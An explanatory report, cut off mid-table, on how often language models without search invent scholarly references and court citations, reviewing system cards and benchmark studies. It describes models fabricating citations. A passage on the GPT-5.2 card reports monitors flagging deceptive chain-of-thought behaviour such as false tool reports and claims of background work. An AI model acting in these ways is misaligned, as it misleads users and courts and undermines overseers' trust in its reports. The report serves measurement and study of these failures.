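# Fabricated references and case citations by reasoning models without search

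## What a fabricated reference is and how it is counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. When a user asks one for sources and it cannot look anything up, some of the papers or court cases in its answer may not exist. The invented ones usually look right, with a correct format, plausible names and a real journal or court that publishes papers or decisions of that kind. Researchers call this hallucination, a term for any fluent falsehood from a model. The problem became widely known in 2023, after two New York lawyers filed a court paper citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Developers now report that their newer models hallucinate far less. Whether that is true of references and case citations depends partly on what counts as a fabrication and what total the fabrications are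 divided by.

### The parts of a reference and of a case citation

An early study of the problem can serve as the specimen. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references that two versions of ChatGPT had written. The record of their own article breaks down like this:

| Field | Real value | How it can be wrong by itself |
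|---|---|---|
| Authors | William H. Walters, Esther Isabelle Wilder | Right first author, invented co-author |
| Title | Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT | A synonym in place of one word |
| Journal | Scientific Reports | Another journal in the same field |
| Year | 2023 | A year or two off |
| Volume and article number | 13, 14045 | Other numbers of the same length |
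| DOI | 10.1038/s41598-023-41032-5 | Leads to a different paper, or nowhere |

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for one work, so a wrong one is easy to spot. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. Publication years are harder to judge, because a paper often appears first as a preprint and a year later in a journal. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, therefore accepts such a gap.

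A US case citation, such as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", has fewer parts. It starts with the names of the two parties. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The number 925 is the volume, and 1339 is the page where the decision starts. The brackets contain the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. A reader can find a decision from its volume, reporter and page without knowing its name.

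The Varghese case does not exist. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in a suit against the airline Avianca, got it from ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited it. Castel (2023), the judge who sanctioned them, traced the details of the fake opinion in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The cited page falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that starts at page 1291 of the same volume and was issued in the cited year, 2019. The docket number belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, an immigrant's suit against the Attorney General. The three judges named on the opinion are real, though one of them sits on another circuit. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit found no party called Varghese in any case since electronic filing began there in 2010.

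### How a model writes a reference from memory

Developers first train a model on a large collection of web pages, books and papers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but has not yet been trained to answer users. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The model learns to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that people prefer, and then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. These later stages may also favour a confident guess over "I don't know". A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

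None of these stages gives the model a catalogue of references. With search off, a model answers from memory alone and writes a reference the way it writes any sentence. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. If a record appeared thousands of times in the training text, one continuation after the first surname is far likelier than the rest at nearly every step, and the model reproduces the whole record. If the record is rare, several continuations are about equally likely, but the model still has to pick one. It then writes each later field to fit a choice that may already be wrong.

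Suppose a reference takes ten choices, and each has a 99% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. The whole reference is then correct with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 70% per choice, the probability falls below 3%, even though each choice is still more likely to be right than wrong.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, traced the parts of one fabricated reference. Asked for papers on RFM analysis (a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Chitturi and Raghunathan are real marketing scholars who wrote together on a different subject. The title matches that of a real paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for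 customer base analysis", up to the word "Using". The journal is also real. Only the numbers in the citation and the end of the title have no identifiable source.

The fake *Varghese* opinion contains a legal counterpart, a citation to "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008)". The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217. The fake citation has the real case's name and volume number but a different reporter, page, court and year.

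Niimi found that as a paper becomes better known, models recall its title and first author first, while co-authors and journal names need far more repetition. This is presumably because people mention a paper by its first author and title and rarely give the rest. Half-remembered references tend to look convincing because the parts a reader would recognise are the most likely to be right.

A chain of thought lets a model draft several candidate references, compare them, and abstain, which here means stating that it cannot supply a reliable reference instead of giving one, but it adds no records to the model's memory. Without search, a reasoning model could therefore plausibly fabricate less than a non-reasoning model, though how much less has to be measured.

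### Fabricated, wrong in part, or misrepresented

A fabricated reference is one that matches no real work, or whose parts belong to different works. A reference with errors points to a real work but has a wrong author, year, journal, page or identifier. A misrepresented source is a real work cited for a claim it does not contain.

Telling fabrication from error takes some judgement. Another of Niimi's examples lists the authors and journal of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known article on generative adversarial networks, but the title it gives ends in "A Review and New Perspectives", unlike either of the group's two articles on the subject. Niimi graded it as a real work with mistakes, but someone else could fairly call it a fabrication, since no article with that title by those authors exists.

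Each research team settles such cases with its own rule. Walters and Wilder called a work real if they could find a match or near-match on both title and authors, and treated a wrong journal as a mere error. Topaz and colleagues required a title at least 90% similar to that of an indexed paper, and a person reviewed each candidate. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored references from 0 to 100 and accepted scores of 80 or more. Title similarity had a weight of 60, authors and year 20 each, and journal and DOI none. A reference with a perfect title, the right year and entirely wrong authors therefore scores 80 and passes, but if the year is also wrong it scores 60 and counts as hallucinated, though the paper exists. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 65 cuts the measured hallucination rate from 45.3% to 16.7% on the same 7,824 references.

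Legal researchers are stricter about mismatched parts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the name and the reporter citation point to different cases. Their example is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the reporter citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Their rule seems right for law, since a judge who looks up the reporter citation will find the wrong case.

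Checkers detect fabrication mostly by looking references up in an index, a database that shows whether a work exists. PubMed covers biomedical papers, Crossref and OpenAlex cover scholarly work in general, and the free CourtListener and the subscription service Westlaw cover US court opinions. The checker searches for the title or the address and sees whether a matching record comes back. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, which programs use to query CourtListener, returns one code when it finds a case, another when a well-formed address matches nothing, and a third when several cases fit. Several cases can fit without any fabrication, for example when two short decisions share a printed page.

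Failing to find a reference in an index is weaker evidence than finding it, because no index is complete. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations, taken from appeals briefs filed before 2022, that CourtListener could not find. Naser used web search to recheck a sample of 75 references that the scoring had marked as hallucinated, and 8 were real. Careful researchers therefore search several indexes and then check by hand any references they did not find. To detect errors in a real reference, they also compare its fields with the index record.

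A misrepresented source passes all of these checks because its title, authors and numbers are correct, so someone has to read it to find the error. Liu and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania brief that relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove in a defamation suit. The case is real and the citation is correct, but the opinion does not contain that rule. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that finding misquotations and wrong page references within a real opinion also requires the text. In medicine, misrepresentation is harder to judge because several papers may support the same statement, and Topaz and colleagues left that question to experts. Fabrication rates therefore do not measure misrepresentation, and a model that stopped inventing papers could still cite real ones for claims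 they do not make.

### Search off, search on

A model with search on can look things up while it answers, so the results measure the model and the search engine together, not just the model's memory. Readers of these studies have to check whether search was on, which is not always obvious.

Whether a model searches the web depends more on the product than on the model's name. A programming interface (API) lets software send text to a model and get text back, without web search by default. OpenAI instructs developers to enable search in each request, and even then the model may not use it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the consumer chatbot searches depending on the question, and users can also switch search on by hand. The same question put to the same model on the same day could therefore return references from memory through one product and links from the web through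 the other.

Topaz and colleagues used programming interfaces without web search, so their figures reflect what the models recall from memory. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a study based on orthopaedic guidelines, tested the default chat product instead, and the researchers caution that browsing conditions differed from those in the earlier study they use for comparison. A low fabrication rate from a chat product may mean that the model remembers better, that it searched, or both. A high rate through a programming interface may not reflect what a lawyer or student gets from a chat product that searches automatically.

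### Three ways of counting

The fabrication rate depends on the denominator, even when everyone agrees on which references are fabricated. In an example with invented numbers, researchers send each of two imaginary models 100 requests for one reference, then have each model write documents with a reference list. The example assumes that a model fabricates the same share of its references in both settings.

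| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests answered with a reference | 100 | 40 |
| Fabricated references | 20 | 12 |
| Fabricated per request | 20% | 12% |
| Fabricated per request answered | 20% | 30% |
| References in a typical document | 12 | 5 |
| Fabricated references per document | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Model B looks better per request because it abstained 60 times, and an abstention cannot be a fabrication. It is clearly worse per reference given. It looks better per document, but only because its reference lists are short. A reader who wants usable sources might still prefer Model A, whose typical document has nearly ten real references, compared with three and a half for Model B.

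Abstention has the same effect in real data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did give a reference, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Which model is safer depends on the reader. Abstaining does no harm to someone who then goes to a library, and it is arguably the right response when memory fails, but it doesn't show that a model remembers more papers. Some prompts also leave little room to abstain. Niimi's asked for five papers per topic in a fixed format with no additional explanation.

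A longer reference list can offset a lower fabrication rate. In Walters and Wilder's study, GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5, but it listed 9.9 works per paper, compared with 5.3, so the number of fabricated references per paper fell only from about 2.9 to about 1.8. List length also varies between competing models. Naser got 3,555 references from GPT-5-mini and 8,952 from Meta's Llama 4 Scout with identical prompts.

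For a court or a journal, one fabricated reference may be enough to cause trouble, and then the relevant number is the chance that a document contains at least one. If each reference has the same probability *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others, that chance in a document with *n* references is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rate of 1% sounds negligible. In a brief with 40 citations it gives about one chance in three. (Real fabrications probably cluster, since an obscure topic makes all the references on it harder to recall, so for a given average rate the true chance would be somewhat lower.)

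Several kinds of evidence help show whether the gains in factual accuracy that developers report extend to references and case citations. Developers publish factuality tests, which may not involve references. Some researchers ask models for scholarly papers, medical references or court cases and look up each answer, while others vary the topic or the training to find out what makes a model fabricate references. Auditors search published papers and court filings for fabrications that nobody caught beforehand, but they usually cannot tell which model wrote them or how many others were caught in time. Other tests measure how much fabrication is removed by turning search on or adding a checking step afterwards. The question for all of them is whether false references have become rarer where they do harm, such as in medical articles and court briefs.

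## What developers' factuality tests report

The claim that newer reasoning models invent less rests largely on system cards, which developers publish with new models to report results from safety and reliability tests. OpenAI's cards include hallucination figures for a series of models from 2025 and 2026, and these figures rise at first.

### Why o3 looked worse than o1

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but said it needed more research to understand the cause.

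The two rates for each model add up to less than 100%, so they are presumably shares of all questions, and the model left the rest unanswered. If so, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Of the answers each model gave, 25% were wrong for o1 and 36% for o3. Less abstention therefore explains much of the rise, as the questions o1 skipped were probably harder.

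Outsiders cannot check this, because PersonQA is an internal test. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines and noted in *21st April 2025* (Willison, 2025) that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of the test. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, the rise was smaller, from 44% wrong for o1 to 51% for o3.

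### GPT-5 in ordinary conversations

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the opposite result. GPT-5's two main models were gpt-5-main, which answers at once and replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that replaced o3. OpenAI said it had worked to reduce hallucinations both with and without search.

For its main result, OpenAI gave the models prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with search on. Another language model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked the wrong ones. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3. gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per answer and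 o3 made 7.7, so the lower error rate did not come from writing much less. These averages work out to roughly one wrong claim in every three answers from gpt-5-thinking and about one in every answer from o3.

OpenAI had people independently judge a sample of the claims, and they agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to catch more errors than the people did. Still, a 25% disagreement rate is large next to an error rate of 4.5%. The same grader marked every model, though, so the ranking is probably sound.

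This is good evidence that ChatGPT became more reliable in everyday use, but weak evidence about references, because search was on and most conversations contain few references or none. As a hypothetical example, if references made up 2% of all claims and half of them were fabricated, they would add only one percentage point to the share of wrong claims. The total could then fall from 12.7% to 4.5% without any improvement in references.

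### Long answers, with search off and on

OpenAI also compared the models with search off, using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact's questions, which a language model wrote, ask for detailed answers about objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. To grade each answer, o3 first listed every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the answer, looked up each claim online and marked it true, false or unsure.

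The percentages below are the shares of claims that were wrong. They come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The second chart does not include GPT-4o.

| Prompts | Search | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | off | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| LongFact, objects | off | 1.4% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
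| FActScore | off | 3.7% | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| LongFact, concepts | on | 0.7% | 4.5% | – |
| LongFact, objects | on | 0.8% | 5.1% | – |
| FActScore | on | 1.0% | 5.7% | – |

(The search-off figures for GPT-4o assume that it has the last bar in each group of the chart. The neighbouring bars, for gpt-5-main, are 0.8%, 1.3% and 6.9%, and swapping the two models would not change how GPT-4o compares with gpt-5-thinking.)

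OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings, which matches the table. But o3 is a weak baseline. With search off, GPT-4o, a 2024 model line that does not reason before answering, did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets and worse on biographies. So on LongFact, the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 mostly reversed o3's high error rate. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was clearly lower than GPT-4o's only on biographies.

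In a long answer about a broad concept, a model can also keep to facts that thousands of web pages repeat and leave out less certain dates and names. It is less able to do this in a list of references, because every entry needs authors, a title, a journal and a year.

### Short answers from memory

SimpleQA doesn't offer that choice because each question has one short answer. The GPT-5 card contains results with search off, and the last two columns below are calculated from those results by subtraction and division.

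| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

SimpleQA is arguably the closest of OpenAI's published tests to reciting a reference. Like a SimpleQA answer, a second author's name or the year of a court decision is a fact that the model either remembers or does not. Producing references is easier in one way, because a user who asks for papers on a topic lets the model pick the ones it knows best, but harder in another, because a reference needs several such facts to be right at once. SimpleQA percentages therefore cannot be used as fabrication rates, but a change in them seems a fair guide to how much a model's recall of exact details has changed.

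By that guide, the gain from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was small. Correct answers rose by one percentage point and wrong answers fell by six, almost entirely because gpt-5-thinking declined 5% of the questions while o3 declined almost none. OpenAI described the improvement in hallucination rate as slight. The six-point fall is also close to the five-point difference between OpenAI's two measurements of o3, which showed 51% wrong answers in April 2025 and 46% in August. OpenAI noted that its comparison figures come from the latest version of each model.

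The largest change was in the small reasoning models. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered about as many questions correctly as o4-mini (22% against 24%), but it answered 26% wrongly, against 75% for o4-mini, because it declined about half of the questions. Developers can evidently train a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong without giving it more knowledge. Such a model would presumably give fewer references when asked for them, and fewer fabricated ones. However, 54% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini did give were wrong, the same share as for GPT-4o.

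### OpenAI's cards from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed its tests after GPT-5. The hallucination sections of the five later cards discussed here, and of the August 2026 update, contain no SimpleQA scores and no separate counts of references. OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took prompts from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and it used such conversations again for the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026 and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026.

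OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), report a broader test of the default ChatGPT models, using three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged, and "high stakes" questions about medicine, law and finance.

| Model and date | Prompts | Search | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Typical conversations | On for the topic results | On par with or slightly better than its predecessors |
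| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Flagged by users | Not stated | Claims "23% more likely" to be correct than GPT-5.4's, answers with an error 3% rarer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Three difficult sets | Not stated | Significant improvements on GPT-5.3 Instant, largest on high-stakes prompts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Not stated | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Three difficult sets | Not stated | Error rates about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's |
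| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Not stated | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The three difficult sets are the tests closest to the fields where a false citation does harm. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the medical, legal and financial prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations. The two cards may not be comparable, but if they are, combining the 52.5% drop with the 60% reduction reported in August would mean that the error rate on high-stakes prompts fell by about four fifths within a few months. The claims in these answers could be drug doses, tax thresholds or filing deadlines as easily as citations. The grading model had web access in these tests, but OpenAI did not say whether the tested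 models did.

OpenAI also warned that error rates on such prompts do not reflect normal use. It chose the prompts because earlier models had tended to fail on them. In *GPT 5.5*, a critique of the GPT-5.5 card, thezvi pointed out that this should give any new model a small advantage. Even a model that was no better on average would get some of those questions right, because some of its mistakes would fall on different questions.

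The GPT-5.5 result also depends on what OpenAI counted. Claims cannot be 23% more likely to be correct if over 81% of GPT-5.4's were already right, so the figure probably means that wrong claims became 23% rarer. OpenAI attributed the much smaller gain per answer to GPT-5.5 making more claims in each one. In an invented example, an answer with 10 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, has about a 40% chance of containing an error. If the error rate per claim falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answer grows to 12 or 13 claims, that chance is still about 39%. Longer reference lists can likewise offset a lower fabrication rate per reference when fabricated references are counted per document.

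Results from different system cards can't be combined into one trend. In GPT-5's own card, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In the GPT-5.2 card, as reported by the news site Aigazine, the figures for GPT-5 were 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. Since one rate fell and the other rose, the prompts or the grading must have changed. Within the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5.1 looks slightly worse than GPT-5, with 1.5% of claims wrong and a major error in 8.8% of answers, while GPT-5.2 had 0.8% of claims wrong.

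For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also sorted the prompts by topic. With search on, the hallucination rate was below 1% of all claims in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions and work on academic essays, where users are likely to want case citations and references. The rate could still be much higher among the few claims that are references, and the result does not apply to a model that answers from memory.

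The same card does mention citations once, under deception. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI had automated monitors read its chains of thought in a large sample of real traffic. They flagged 1.6% of the traffic as deceptive, against 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception included "fabricating facts or citations", but also false reports about tools, overconfident answers and claims to be working in the background. OpenAI published only the total, so the drop might have little to do with citations. A similar test in the GPT-5.5 card suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, and said it would investigate.

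OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark appears to test for false statements that a model makes about its own capabilities, because the post elsewhere describes Astra as three times less likely to make those, which fits the ratio of the scores. Another result is more relevant to references. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the models failed to admit this in their final answers. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. A user who asks for sources when search is down would want that admission, but the test did not measure what a model recalls if it answers anyway.

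### Guessing instead of abstaining

AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent company Artificial Analysis, still measures recall without search. It covers 42 fields of economic importance. Its accuracy figure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Its hallucination rate, unusually, counts only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not know.

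The same formula, applied to the SimpleQA figures above, gives 100% for o3, 93% for GPT-4o, 89% for gpt-5-thinking and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lowest rate, it also has the fewest correct answers. A high rate on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false, and two models with the same rate can differ greatly in how much they know.

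GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test when it came out, but Zieminski quotes Artificial Analysis as finding it more likely to answer when it does not know. When asked for references, such a model would cite more real papers from memory, but it would also invent more on topics it knows little about.

Models' factual knowledge has grown since GPT-5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, answered 70.8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. It also got 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA. That is well above gpt-5-thinking's 55% on the original, though the questions differ slightly. The small gain between o3 and GPT-5 is therefore a poor basis for predicting how 2026 models handle references. Yet on 100Q-Hard, another set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview answered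 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. The remaining 27% were presumably wrong, which would mean that it guessed on about two thirds of the questions it did not get right.

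## Tests that ask models for scholarly references

OpenAI's factuality tests do not count references separately, so the evidence has to come from researchers who ask models for papers and look up each one. Their first results show a large improvement between two early versions of ChatGPT.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In April 2023, before ChatGPT offered search to most users, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a paper on each of 42 topics, with a bibliography of at least five scholarly works. The topics were typical of first-year writing courses at US universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the UK economy. Walters and Wilder searched for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, the library catalogue WorldCat and other databases. If a work seemed not to exist, they also browsed the cited journal issue.

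The fabrication rate fell from 55% for GPT-3.5 to 18% for GPT-4, but the drop was uneven. It fell from 73% to 18% for journal articles and from 23% to 8% for books. For book chapters it was 70% for both models, though they cited only 33 chapters in total. Chapters may be harder because the model has to get the book's details right as well. More than half of GPT-3.5's fabricated chapters were attributed to books that do not exist either.

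Among references to real works, the share with a substantive error, most often a wrong year, volume or page number, also fell, from 43% to 24%. Together, the two results mean that the share of all references that were both real and free of such errors rose from about 26% to 62%.

This setting is favourable to a model because broad topics with a large literature let it choose works it can recall accurately. Six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder reviewed, mostly of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, found fabrication rates from 17% to 94%, depending on the field and the request. Because both models got the same prompts, the fall from 55% to 18% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

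### Ten models and two cut-offs

Naser extended the comparison to the GPT-5 generation, testing ten models from six developers with search off. The audit covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Naser used some prompts to request the most important papers on a topic and others to request significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and told the models to list at least eight papers and cite only ones they were confident exist. The models produced 69,557 references, which a program looked up in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another index of scholarly papers.

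In the main results, Naser counts only references with a match score of at least 80 as real. References that scored 65 to 79 were classed as probable matches. The table shows the share of references counted as hallucinated with and without the probable matches, and how often other papers have cited the works that scored at least 80.

| Model | References | Hallucinated, cut-off 80 | Hallucinated, cut-off 65 | Median citations of real works |
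|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 743 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 1,133 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 675 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 630 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 668 |
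| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 731 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 359 |

(Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. DeepSeek and Kimi come from Chinese developers and Mistral from a French one.)

At the stricter cut-off of 80, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% to 11.4% from one generation to the next, while that of Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8%. Most of OpenAI's gain disappears at the looser cut-off of 65. GPT-4o-mini gave 3,542 references that scored below 80, but 2,237 of them scored at least 65. Naser had another model with web search check 75 references from this middle group, drawn from all ten models, and 71 were real papers. If the whole middle group is counted as real, GPT-4o-mini has 1,305 hallucinated references, or 16.7%. GPT-5-mini had only 75 references in the middle group, so its rate falls only from 11.4% to 9.3%.

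The gap between the two models therefore shrinks from 33.9 percentage points to 7.4. More than three quarters of the apparent gain came from GPT-5-mini getting the details of real papers right, and the rest from inventing fewer papers. Accurate details matter, but a reader can usually find a real paper from a reference with the wrong year.

The looser cut-off will let through some invented titles attached to a real research team. Correct authors and year earn 40 points, so a title needs to share only about 42% of its words with a real one to reach 65. Judging by the 71 out of 75, though, this is uncommon, and the looser figures are probably closer to the true fabrication rate for most of the models.

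GPT-5-mini's hallucinated references were more often far from any real paper. Of these, 37% scored between 30 and 49, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly every other model. Naser calls references in this range distant chimeras. They made up about 4% of all the references GPT-5-mini gave. For GPT-4o-mini, that share would be at most 1.4%, if distant chimeras were the usual 1% to 3% of its hallucinated references. So GPT-5-mini may have produced more distant chimeras per reference than GPT-4o-mini, while making far fewer mistakes overall.

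The rise for Haiku also shrinks at the looser cut-off, from 8.0 points to 3.6. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have filtered scholarly records out of the training data, made the model more cautious in ways that did not carry over to references, or not tested for references. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The real papers Haiku 4.5 cited also had far fewer citations than those Haiku 3.5 cited, so the newer model may simply have tried to cite more obscure papers.

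Size and field mattered about as much as generation. The larger model did better in both pairs that allow a comparison (GPT-5-mini against GPT-5-nano, and Llama 4 Maverick against Scout). At the stricter cut-off, the rate averaged over all models was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. AI researchers post most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so models have presumably seen far more of the AI literature.

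### Fewer and more famous references

The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, and the real ones were more famous, with median citation counts above 1,000. A typical paper in the four fields has between 50 and 100 citations. Naser suspects that OpenAI trained these models to cite only when confident. That would fit OpenAI's finding that gpt-5-thinking-mini, apparently another name for GPT-5-mini, declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. Such caution matters little to a student who wants the standard works on a topic, but it makes the models less useful to a specialist, who probably knows those works already.

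At the stricter cut-off, the models hallucinated 74.1% of the references they gave when asked for recent papers and 55.0% when asked for foundational ones, but only 41.7% overall. The total must therefore include other references with a much lower rate, which also makes the GPT-5 figures harder to interpret.

The likely source is a third kind of prompt, which listed real papers on a topic and asked the model to select five. The paper does not report how many references came from these prompts, but the number can be estimated from the 1,515 responses each model produced. Requests for references from memory account for 606 of them (101 topics, two kinds of request, three repetitions), and a control condition that told the models not to cite anything accounts for 303. That leaves 606 responses to the selection prompts, which at five papers each would contain 3,030 references copied from a list.

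This fits most of the models. Eight papers for each of the 606 memory requests, plus 3,030 copied ones, makes 7,878 references, and GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824. By the same arithmetic, only about 500 of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 references would have come from memory, less than one per request. These estimates can't be exact, because GPT-5-nano had 767 hallucinated references but would have given only 263 from memory. Either it selected fewer than five papers per list or some copied references failed the match. Still, GPT-5-mini cannot have listed eight papers for most of the memory requests, and much of its 11.4% probably measures copying.

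The drop from 45.3% to 11.4% is good evidence that GPT-5-mini gave users fewer false references, at least with these prompts, but weak evidence that it remembers papers better.

### When the model has to fill the list

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a paper, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references in a given field, and forbade an empty list. The researchers collected 331,809 references. Their program searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), Google Scholar and the general web, and accepted a reference if it found a title at least 90% similar.

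This rule ignores authors and years, so a real title with invented authors counts as valid. Its rejections seem reliable, since the researchers checked 400 of them by hand and agreed with 392. Overall, 50.3% of the references were invalid, and the models' rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent.

Those figures pool two settings, one with search off and one with both online search and a step-by-step reasoning prompt switched on. For seven of the better-known models, the shares of invalid references were:

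| Model | Search off | Search and reasoning prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% | 47.5% |
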